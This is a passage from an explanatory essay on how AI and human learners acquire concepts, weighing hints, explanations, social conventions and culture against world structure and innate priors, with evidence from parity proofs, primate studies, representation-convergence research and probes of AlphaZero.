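TypeNet compares each region of the picture with a set of learned types and adds up the matches over the whole picture, which gives it a rough count of each type. It also solved the versions with ten and twelve symbols, but no network tested fully solved the one with fourteen. TypeNet received no hints about individual symbols. However, its designers built it to suit counting after checking that the task was easy for a network given the symbol counts, so it still benefited from human insight, through its design instead of its labels. In an animal, evolution could have supplied a similar bias without any communication.

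### Where small improvements provably fail

Computer scientists have since found a stronger case for hints in a problem called parity. A learner sees a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Nobody tells it which positions count. (The two groupings of length 10 in the eight-shape example are parities of all three features.)

Suppose that 12 of 25 positions count. A learner that has identified 11 of them is still right only half the time, because the twelfth bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. Partial progress does not reduce error, so the learner can't use its error to guide its search through the 5,200,300 ways to choose 12 positions out of 25. A teacher can break the problem up by revealing the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on. The learner then has to find only one new position at each step. With at most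 25 candidates at each of 12 steps, it has no more than 300 to check.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that learning can fail without such steps. A learner that relies on slightly inaccurate estimates of the slope may make no real progress in any number of training steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that hints can overcome this problem even if the learner later has to do without them. Their learner is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It starts with all the intermediate parities, the training procedure removes them one at a time, and it ends up giving the correct answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result for a transformer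 with several layers, in which training takes log<sub>2</sub> *k* stages for *k* relevant bits, or four stages for 16 bits.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer network on the case with 12 relevant positions out of 25, with 10% of the answers wrong. The network failed when they trained it directly on the answers, but succeeded when they gave it hints at first and gradually removed them.

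Teachers don't all explain things in the same order. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers still learned when the order of the intermediate parities could vary between examples, and the number of examples they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits. Hints can also help a learner that works by trial and error. If it gets a reward only for completing a long chain of parities correctly, its chance of getting one shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes how revealing part of a worked solution makes such a chain learnable.

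These results support the practical claim better than the pentominoes did, because they rule out a whole class of training methods rather than just a few networks. But the difficulty still depends on the method. If all the answers are correct, a learner that treats them as a system of linear equations can find the relevant positions from little more than 25 examples. If some are wrong, researchers believe that no efficient method works. Parity is also an artificial problem, and the proofs don't show that learning "chair" or "promise" is similarly all-or-nothing. The teacher must also already know the answer, so someone must have found it without these hints. Bengio's account of how people combine ideas would explain how only if people can recognise that each part of the solution is useful before they have the rest, which they can't do in parity.

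Learning from hints can also have a drawback. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running total that starts again from zero when it reaches a certain number, like the hours on a clock. The networks failed when they saw only the final total, and succeeded when they saw every intermediate one. After the intermediate totals were removed, many networks still did well on familiar kinds of input, but they did well on unfamiliar kinds much less often than networks that continued to write out every step. The networks that stopped writing out the steps seem to have replaced the procedure with shortcuts.

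### Explanations as something to predict

Bengio's mechanism requires the listener to predict the speaker's words. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested a version of it in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Their agents moved around a simulated room with four objects and got a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. The other properties each appeared on two objects, so an agent had to compare all four.

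During training, some agents also had to predict short texts. One kind described the object in front of the agent, and the other explained why its choice had been right or wrong. The agents didn't need these texts after training. Those that had learned to predict them solved the task more than 90% of the time, in both a flat and a three-dimensional world. Agents trained without the texts stayed near chance in the three-dimensional world. In the flat world, they learned the task when the relevant property was colour or position, but not when it was shape or texture.

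Giving the agents the texts as an additional input did not help, probably because a network can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. Reconstructing the whole image was no substitute for predicting the texts, although an image contains far more information than a sentence. The texts helped because they picked out what mattered. Texts about what the agent was doing worked much better than texts about random objects in the room, and texts about other rooms were useless. This seems to favour a partner who responds over a record, but people could also add such comments to recordings of the agent's behaviour, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest.

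They don't think explanations are necessary, and expect that most of their tasks could be learned from enough data alone. Their explanations also came from a program with full knowledge of the simulated world, not from another agent.

A later experiment casts doubt on whether the helpful information has to be something only a partner could give. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 60 tasks, 15 at each of four levels of difficulty, in a small grid world with hidden rules and a single reward at the end. Some agents also had to predict a short description of their own situation, which gave their position, their goal, the next step towards it, what they were carrying, and whether their last action had brought them closer. The researchers repeated each run with ten different random starts.

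| Difficulty | Effect of predicting the description |
|---|---|
| Easy | None, as agents succeeded either way |
| Medium | Better results on all 15 tasks |
| Hard | Better results on 40% of tasks, with the rest unsolved either way |
| Hardest | None, as agents failed either way |

On the medium tasks examined in more detail, predicting only the goal and the next step hardly helped, while predicting only position and the last action worked about as well as predicting everything. A position sensor could supply much of the position and action information, and the agent's own estimate of its future reward determined whether an action counted as progress. An agent might therefore generate some useful hints for itself.

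Explanations can also determine which of several equally rewarded rules an agent learns, which a better search method cannot do. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any one of these properties earned the same reward. The researchers then tested the agents in rooms where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about only one property chose by that property more than 85% of the time, even when it was shape or texture.

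The texts had this effect because each named a particular colour, shape or texture, and these attributes were combined differently from room to room. A network therefore had to represent shape separately from colour to predict the word for a shape. The rewards fitted more than one rule, as the four labels did in the eight-shape example, and the words supplied the missing prior. A solitary agent could have worked out the rule without words if it had received a reward for an object that was unique in only one respect, but this never happened in training.

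## The argument from culture: some concepts exist only between agents

The shapes and colours in Lampinen's rooms were there for any agent to find, and the explanations only helped to single them out. But there are no examples of money or promises until several agents have a practice of paying or promising. This is the central argument from culture. Its supporters also make claims about how children's minds develop and where new problems come from.

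### From between people to inside the child

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that a child's higher mental abilities begin as interactions with other people. *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions* (Vygotsky, 1978) uses pointing as an example. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away. His mother sees what he wants and comes to help, so the failed grasp affects her instead of the toy. Later the child makes the movement to show her what he wants, and it becomes a simple pointing gesture. Other people thus gave the movement its meaning before the child understood it.

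Vygotsky generalises from pointing to every function in a child's cultural development. Each function "appears twice", first between people and then inside the child, and he explicitly includes the formation of concepts. Talking to others likewise turns inward and becomes silent thought. But pointing only illustrates the idea, and Vygotsky admits that psychologists knew just "the barest outline" of the process. Even if children learn in this order, a different kind of learner might acquire the same concepts in another way.

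The psychologist Michael Tomasello has tried to identify what a child needs for this process to work. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, argue that humans have a special ability and desire to share goals, plans and experiences with others. One form of this sharing is joint attention, in which two agents attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does.

Joint attention helps with the problem of the linguist and the rabbit. If an adult points at a bucket for no apparent reason, he could mean its colour, its material or its contents. But if he and a child are playing a hiding game, he almost certainly means the toy is in the bucket. The shared game works as a prior over what he might mean. Infants of 14 months infer that the toy is there, but apes generally don't, although they can follow the direction of the finger.

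Apes do better when the person is a rival. In an experiment that Tomasello and Carpenter describe, a human first competed with the ape for food and then reached unsuccessfully for the bucket that contained it. The reach looked much like pointing, but this time the apes found the food. Tomasello and Carpenter suggest that apes understand a competitor who wants something, but not a partner who wants to inform them.

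### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a broader version of this theory. If humans were simply more intelligent than apes, young children should do better than apes on every task. If humans have a special ability to learn from others, young children should be ahead only on social tasks, because they have not yet absorbed much of their culture.

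The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, and the children had been talking for about a year. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests. These are the overall scores and some of the individual results:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
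| Tracking a reward when its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a person's cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children's social advantage depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the children also did better on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Humans might therefore be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would give a learner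 a prior that is useful for dealing with people but not specifically social.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the apes and children differed in much more than species. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old and took the tests in cages. The children had grown up with people who pointed things out to them every day, while most of the apes had not. Herrmann and colleagues had found that the apes were bolder than the children in new situations, so shyness is an unlikely explanation, but boldness can't make up for the years of practice with pointing that most of the apes lacked.

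Leavens and colleagues also mention an earlier pointing experiment in which two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Two animals are a very small sample, but if the result is typical, it supports the view that the skill depends more on social partners than on an inborn human ability.

The tie on the physical tasks may not mean much either, because the tests may be too coarse to detect differences that matter. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, and their results were largely comparable to the apes'. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but all the children they tested had grown up in one.

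### Five herders and five pastures

Some concepts seem to require a society for a more basic reason, which is that they depend on conventions. A convention is a regularity that members of a group follow because they expect the others to follow it, even though a different one would have worked as well. In *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis (1969) explains conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, if a phone call is cut off, one person must call back while the other waits. It hardly matters who does which, but both need to expect the same thing. A rule that the original caller calls back solves the problem.

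Ownership can begin in the same way. Lewis imagines people who want to divide up grazing land and don't much care who gets which part. If there are five herders and five pastures, the herders can choose in 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 ways, and in 120 of these each herder has a separate pasture. If they chose at random, they would avoid a clash only about 4% of the time. But once they have settled into one of the 120 arrangements, each herder stays put because the others do, and nobody can do better by moving alone.

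A solitary learner that surveyed the valley before the herders came could have measured the soil, the water and the grass. If it knew enough about herders, it might even have predicted that they would divide the land. But it could not have predicted that the north pasture would be Ana's, because nothing in the valley determined that. The almost 7 bits of information needed to pick out one of 120 equally good arrangements come from the herders' history together.

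Lewis built his theory on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games, but it resembles the account of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises. For Hume, people own their goods because there is a convention of leaving those goods in their possession. Similarly, saying "I promise" commits the speaker only because, by convention, people who say it and then break their word are penalised. Money is whatever traders accept because they expect others to accept it, which in Lewis's examples could be gold, banknotes or goats.

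These facts are real even though they are conventional. Ana owns the north pasture, and anyone who thinks Ben owns it is wrong. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers have described conventions that a single thinker could adopt, such as a measuring standard. A solitary learner could choose its own unit of length, but it could not own a pasture, because part of owning a pasture is that other people keep off it.

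The argument covers only some human-relevant concepts. For example, there were five pastures before anyone divided them up, and a herder who thinks there are six is wrong whatever the others expect.

### Learning a convention by watching

The strongest claim about social priors is that no amount of solitary experience would be enough to learn certain human concepts. This looks most plausible for concepts like ownership, because a world without other agents would contain no instances to learn from. A very able lone agent might still work out that such practices are possible, as game theorists do on paper. At most, the argument shows that a society has to exist, and it leaves open whether the learner has to belong to it.

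An observer could learn who owns a pasture just by watching, without communicating with anyone. Suppose it sees Ana's cattle in the north pasture every day and considers two explanations equally likely: she owns the pasture, or she just has a habit of going there. Then Ana goes away for five days, and Ben keeps his cattle out even though the pasture has the best grass in the valley. If Ana merely had a habit, Ben would use the pasture on, say, half of such days, so the chance of his staying out for all five would be 1 in 32. If she owned it, he would always stay out. The observer can now be 97% sure that she owns it.

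When everybody respects a boundary, an observer never sees what happens to trespassers. The observer could wait for someone to cross it by mistake, but that might take years. A participant can ask, or drive a cow across the line to find out. AIXI has a difficulty similar to the observer's, because it learns little about actions it doesn't take.

The observer also needs to form hypotheses about what people expect of one another. Suppose Ana and Ben shake hands one day, and from then on Ben's cattle graze in the north. An observer that tracks only habits has to start collecting data again, while one that considers expectations can draw the right conclusion from the handshake alone, if it has seen such a deal before. This second observer doesn't need partners, but it still has a social prior, because it assumes that the valley contains agents with expectations.

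### What makes a continuation correct

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a problem that seems to affect all concepts, including "square" and "seven". A simplicity prior explains why a learner who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, but Wittgenstein asked what makes 10 the correct next number. The numbers so far fit many rules, and the learner's inclination to say 10 doesn't make it correct, since people are sometimes inclined to say the wrong thing.

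Saul Kripke gave the best-known reading of these passages in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) builds its discussion around it. Kripke develops Wittgenstein's question into a challenge to the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the solution he finds in Wittgenstein is that people judge that a woman means green by "green" if they observe that she uses the word as they do. Judgements about meaning therefore involve a community of speakers, and a private language is impossible.

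If this is right, a solitary learner has no standard by which it could be applying a concept wrongly. Rewards would provide a partial standard, since a learner that finds food under squares goes hungry when it lifts a triangle, but they leave open how it should treat shapes it has not yet met. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works. Even if it does, the community tests how someone uses a concept, not how she acquired it. A machine that learned its groupings alone would pass if people later found that those groupings matched their own.

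### Meanings that change from one moment to the next

The herders' arrangement lasts for years, so an observer has plenty of time to learn it. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues that people also create conventions on the spot and may drop them a moment later. He describes a two-player game in which each of three boxes contains either a banana, which wins both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them many points. One player, the sender, knows what is in each box and can put one token on one box. The other, the receiver, then decides which boxes to open.

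| What both players know | Where the sender usually puts the token | What the receiver opens |
|---|---|---|
| There is one banana | On the banana | The marked box |
| There are two bananas | On the scorpion | Both unmarked boxes |
| There are two bananas, but the receiver can open only one box | On a banana | The marked box |

The token's meaning reverses between the first two versions, and players understood this at once. They could not develop habits together, because the experimenters anonymously paired them with new partners for every round. Senders were also much less likely to mark the scorpion when they knew the receiver had not been told how many bananas there were.

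Chater's explanation is "virtual bargaining". Each player imagines what the two would agree on if they could talk beforehand, and then acts as if they had agreed. This works only if both use common knowledge, meaning things that both know, both know that the other knows, and so on.

An observer who had watched a thousand rounds with one banana would conclude that the token means "banana". In the first round with two bananas, it would therefore open the scorpion's box. To avoid this mistake, it would have to reason as the players do. It could try this without having played, because the advantage of marking the scorpion follows from the rules of the game.

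The rules alone don't determine which code the players use, however. With three boxes, six codes would show equally well where the scorpion is. In one, the token goes one box to the right of the scorpion, counting round from the last box to the first. People ignore such codes and mark the scorpion itself. Chater points out that the enormous number of unnatural codes may not matter as long as both players share the same biases when they search for a code. The players therefore rely on a prior they already share, not one they get from communication.

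Humans can take shared biases for granted because they have similar brains and upbringings, but Chater thinks an AI system would need to have them built in or learn them. He doubted that language models were close to managing this. However, his examples, such as the answer that the sun has one eye, came from GPT-3, a model from 2020, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### When partners are not enough

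Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. To work out what someone means, an agent has to find a reason for that person's behaviour. Bennett argues that this works only if the two have similar compulsions and experiences, so that they solve similar tasks in similar ways. An agent with very different needs could therefore live among talkative people for years without understanding them, and they might not notice its signals.

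An intelligent machine might be especially hard to understand because it would compress information so well. Any pattern left in a message can be used to shorten it further, so a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. Bennett suggests that communicating with and controlling such a machine may require giving it humanlike compulsions and experiences, as well as limiting its intelligence.

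The apes' trouble with pointing fits this view. They understood an outstretched arm when the person wanted the food for himself, a motive they share, but not when he wanted to help. But Bennett's condition seems too strong as a strict requirement. Biologists have no need for nectar, yet they can read the dances honey bees use to tell each other where to find food. The program that worked out which café Alice preferred had no need for coffee either. Similar needs may work like any other good prior, reducing the number of explanations an agent has to consider. Whether similar needs are required or only helpful, a learner gains little from a partner if it can't guess what the partner is trying to do.

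### Other agents as a source of new problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) gives a different reason for surrounding a learner with others. In its example, someone plays Go alone, placing black stones on a board of 19 by 19 points to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to fill the edge, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. Once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. An opponent with white stones turns this into a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

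A designer could keep a lone agent learning by building new worlds for it, but this takes a lot of work. Other agents provide new challenges without this extra work. Whenever one of them improves, the others' strategies work less well, and they have to find better ones. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum.

This could even work for the agent with the dogmatic prior, which stayed silent because it expected signalling to lead to hell. If a rival took so much of the agent's reward that silence yielded less than the little it expected from signalling, the agent might try a signal without any added curiosity.

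Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, apply the argument to AI systems that learn from stored data. They argue that a program trained on everything people knew before the experiments that led to quantum physics could not have predicted the results. An agent that acts can produce new data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into a routine and stops producing it. Other agents keep changing the world it learns from, which gives it new data.

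Both groups admit that this doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, the players can keep adapting to each other forever and just repeat the same strategies. Leibo and colleagues think humans escape such cycles because their cultures preserve earlier solutions for a very long time. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conceded in 2024 that groups of artificial agents still failed to build one innovation on another as human cultures do. Endless problems also don't have to come from other agents. A lone agent could set itself harder and harder mathematical theorems to prove and never run out.

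Even where the argument succeeds, it explains why an agent's abilities keep growing, not why its concepts would resemble human ones. Some resemblance could come from facing the same problems as humans. If the five herders shared one pasture, each would gain by adding cattle until the grass was gone. To prevent this, they might appoint a watchman, and then they would need someone to check that the watchman did his job. Artificial agents that share a resource could also need rules and penalties.

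Agents that face the same problem as people can still end up with different ideas about it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against copies of itself. It rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves that human experts use, but later in training it abandoned some of them for new variations. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess the same way and surprised human players with how it sacrificed pieces for positional advantages. By 2019 these sacrifices were influencing professional chess.

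## The case for the solitary learner: the world's structure and inborn machinery

If a program can rediscover joseki by playing against itself, an agent that learns alone might also arrive at other human concepts. Supporters can appeal to the structure of the world or to inborn assumptions, which a designer could build into a machine.

### What matters far away

A metal gear consists of countless small pieces, and all of them rattle slightly. The rattling makes almost no difference to the next gear, let alone to the hands of the clock. What matters there is how far the gear as a whole has turned. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses this example to explain what makes a concept good. A learner can work out the rotation from many different parts of the gear and then use it to make predictions about all the others. If *X* and *Y* are the positions of two pieces that are far apart, and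 *R* is the rotation, then

P(*X*, *Y* | *R*) = P(*X* | *R*) · P(*Y* | *R*).

In other words, once a learner knows *R*, observing one piece no longer helps it to predict the other.

Two learners could therefore acquire the same concept from different data. Suppose each piece is randomly out of place by about one degree. One learner averages 100 pieces on the left of the gear, and another averages 100 on the right. Each average is off by about 0.1 degrees, so the two usually agree to within 0.2 or 0.3 degrees.

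The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes, in his natural abstraction hypothesis, that a short summary can hold the information about a thing that matters far away from it. He also proposes that many kinds of learner will find the same summaries, and that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.

The hypothesis could help the learner that perceived "matching" (large and black, or small and white) instead of colour. Suppose that black shapes get warm in the sun and large ones are hard to lift. Half of the matching shapes are large and black and the other half are small and white, so knowing only that a shape matches doesn't help predict its warmth or weight. Colour predicts warmth and size predicts weight, so a learner that keeps track of consequences has a reason to adopt them as features, even if nobody around it has a word for "black".

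No theorem guarantees that the summaries are short. If a row of scribes copies a book perfectly, the only adequate summary of what reaches the far end is the whole book. Wentworth claims that the summaries turn out to be short in our world, so the hypothesis depends on evidence about what learners find.

### Comparing two networks

Much of the evidence comes from neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks with different training data and goals are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In their analogy, pictures and texts are shadows of one world, and a network trained on either would gradually learn to model that world.

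A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks' lists can differ in length and order, so comparing them number by number would be pointless. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
2. Give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model.
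3. For each picture, find the ten others whose representations are closest to it. Do the same for each caption.
4. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same in both networks, divide by ten, and average over all the pairs.

Two identical representations score 1, and two unrelated ones score about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations tended to match those of the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those that could do many tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones.

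In one case, models that had learned which words occur together in text arranged colours much as people see them. Arranging colours by which ones occur together in photographs gave roughly the same result.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. A network that learns to tell things that occurred close together from random pairs ends up, under mild conditions, with similarities that equal

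log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*))]

plus a constant. This quantity measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a picture network and a caption network must end up with the same similarities.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one, so the proof applies least to the concepts that are hardest to photograph. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they concede that networks with fundamentally different information cannot converge completely.

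### Agreement on categories but not on details

Some of the reported convergence was a side effect of network size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that on several common measures, wider networks score higher even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a match by chance alone.

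To correct for this, they randomly shuffled the captions among the pictures and recomputed the score, repeating this many times. If *s* is the original score and τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.08 if τ is 0.35.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a model's language ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used measure that compares the representations as a whole, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that the networks' representations are becoming more similar in which things are close to each other, but not in how close those things are.

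That agreement may reach beyond immediate neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each network into a single tree, using the shortest links possible. More capable networks agreed more on which items the tree linked, even after the correction. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) had described the trend as limited to the nearest-neighbour measure, and had found no consensus on what the networks were converging to. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the Platonic hypothesis claims one of the strictest forms of agreement but rests on evidence of one of the loosest.

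Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that vision and language networks agree much less on which items are most alike when the collection is larger. Among only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and two networks can agree on it because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the vision network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, and both are sensible matches. When each item's ten nearest neighbours were compared, the vision-language score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the drop wasn't just a result of having more items to choose from.

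The score did hold steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend, because they kept improving on tests of reasoning and knowledge without aligning more closely with vision networks.

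These results undermine the idea of a single shared representation, but human concepts may not require one. A speaker and a hearer can share the concept "dog" even if one would sort dogs by pose and the other by breed. Many everyday nouns name broad categories, and the networks agree fairly well on those.

A more serious difficulty is that people selected the training data. They photograph things that interest them, center them in the frame, and write captions about them. A network trained on such pictures is not a solitary learner, even if it never sees a word, because it learns from a record of human choices. Two networks might both group dogs together because dogs form a natural category, or because photographers treat them as one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. They also report that robotics has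 not yet shown the same degree of convergence. A better test would use networks trained on data from sensors that no person had aimed.

### Assumptions present at birth

Even if the world favours certain concepts, a learner might need a great deal of data to find them. Nativists think humans are born with a head start. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*) of inborn algorithms, inborn ways of representing things, inborn knowledge, and experience. For a blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny, though it can't be exactly zero, for the reason the eight shapes illustrated.

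The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls the inborn part core knowledge. In an email that Marcus quotes, she lists at least six systems:

| System | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Objects | Things and how they move |
| Agents | Intentions, actions and what an agent can perceive |
| Social beings | Who engages with whom, and the sense that others have experiences |
| Number | Approximate quantities |
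| Places | Distance and direction, for finding the way |
| Shapes | Forms, for recognising kinds of things |

She doubts that there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would need extra information to know which one to use.

Some of the evidence comes from learners with almost no experience. Marcus cites studies in which newborns could tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and fetuses late in pregnancy could tell upright faces from upside-down ones. Spelke argues that it is hard to see how a learner could get abstractions like "object" or "set" just by associating sensations.

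Chollet made core knowledge part of his definition of intelligence. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. A program with thousands of built-in chess openings may play well without being intelligent in this sense. To compare people with machines fairly, a test should therefore rely on the same priors for both, and Chollet chose core knowledge because people already have it. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules involve objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, and solving the puzzles doesn't require language or knowledge of a particular culture.

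Evolution may build in knowledge that an animal could have learned from experience, because learning it would be slow or dangerous. Marcus gives the example of a young ibex on a cliff, which could fall while learning by trial and error where to put its feet. Evidence about infants therefore supports the claim that a learner needs good priors in practice more than the claim that it needs them in principle.

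Researchers also disagree about whether machines need the same priors. In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed building ten things into AI systems, including objects, causality, sets and places. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus points out that convolution, the subject of LeCun's best-known work, is also built-in knowledge. This design lets a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears in an image.

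Two of Spelke's six systems concern other agents, so they are social priors as well as inborn ones. Evolution may have favoured them because our ancestors lived in groups, where babies who paid attention to faces and voices were more likely to thrive. If so, the nativists and the social school can both be right, because a baby needs no partner to acquire these priors, but they would not have evolved if our ancestors had lived alone.

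### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero shows what an agent can learn without human games or communication. It trained by playing against copies of itself, which sent no messages. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside its network.

The researchers took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions with formulas for such things as king safety, threats and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then computed the value of each concept in positions from 100,000 randomly chosen human games.

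The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each of which turns a position into 16,384 numbers. For each concept and layer, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. They penalised large weights, so the probe could use only a small part of the layer. They measured success on new positions by *r*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

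As a control, probes on the raw board measured how much of a concept was easy to compute without the network. A second control, probes trained to predict random numbers, tested whether the method would find a "concept" in anything.

Many human concepts became readable during AlphaZero's million training steps. The probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation did badly at first, began to improve substantially after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, their *r*<sup>2</sup> was above 0.75 after the tenth layer. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run from scratch gave very similar results.

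AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones. Some human concepts, including one that counts the pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to read at any stage. Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became harder to read in the later layers as training went on, which fits earlier observations that AlphaZero evaluates material differently. AlphaZero's preferred openings also developed differently from those in the history of human chess.

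### Decodable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that a concept is decodable from the network's internal numbers, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a learner stores the size, shape and colour of each of the eight shapes, but gets food from all the squares and nothing else, so it acts on shape alone. A probe could decode "black" perfectly from its memory, even though the learner would behave the same way if it were colour-blind.

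McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A probe may also pick up something that merely tends to accompany the concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar worry that supporters of the Platonic hypothesis could mistake accidental correlations for a shared picture of reality. It suggests paying more attention to how networks use their representations.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the relevant numbers and see whether its behaviour changes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero. They represented a concept as a direction *v* among the numbers *z* of one layer, and shifted the layer towards it:

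*z*′ = (1 − α)*z* + αβ(‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖)*v*,

where α and β control the size of the shift, and ‖*z*‖ and ‖*v*‖ are the lengths of *z* and *v*. For the test they used puzzles with human strategic themes, 100 for each theme. Shifting the layer towards a theme could help AlphaZero find the right moves in puzzles on that theme, especially when the direction had also predicted the theme well in new positions. So at least some human concepts affect what AlphaZero does.

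Researchers have also intervened on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that in certain positions its network looks ahead to future moves even without a separate search program. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and changing the numbers for the squares involved in those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. A concept that a network uses may therefore not determine what it does in a particular case.

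### Concepts that grandmasters lacked

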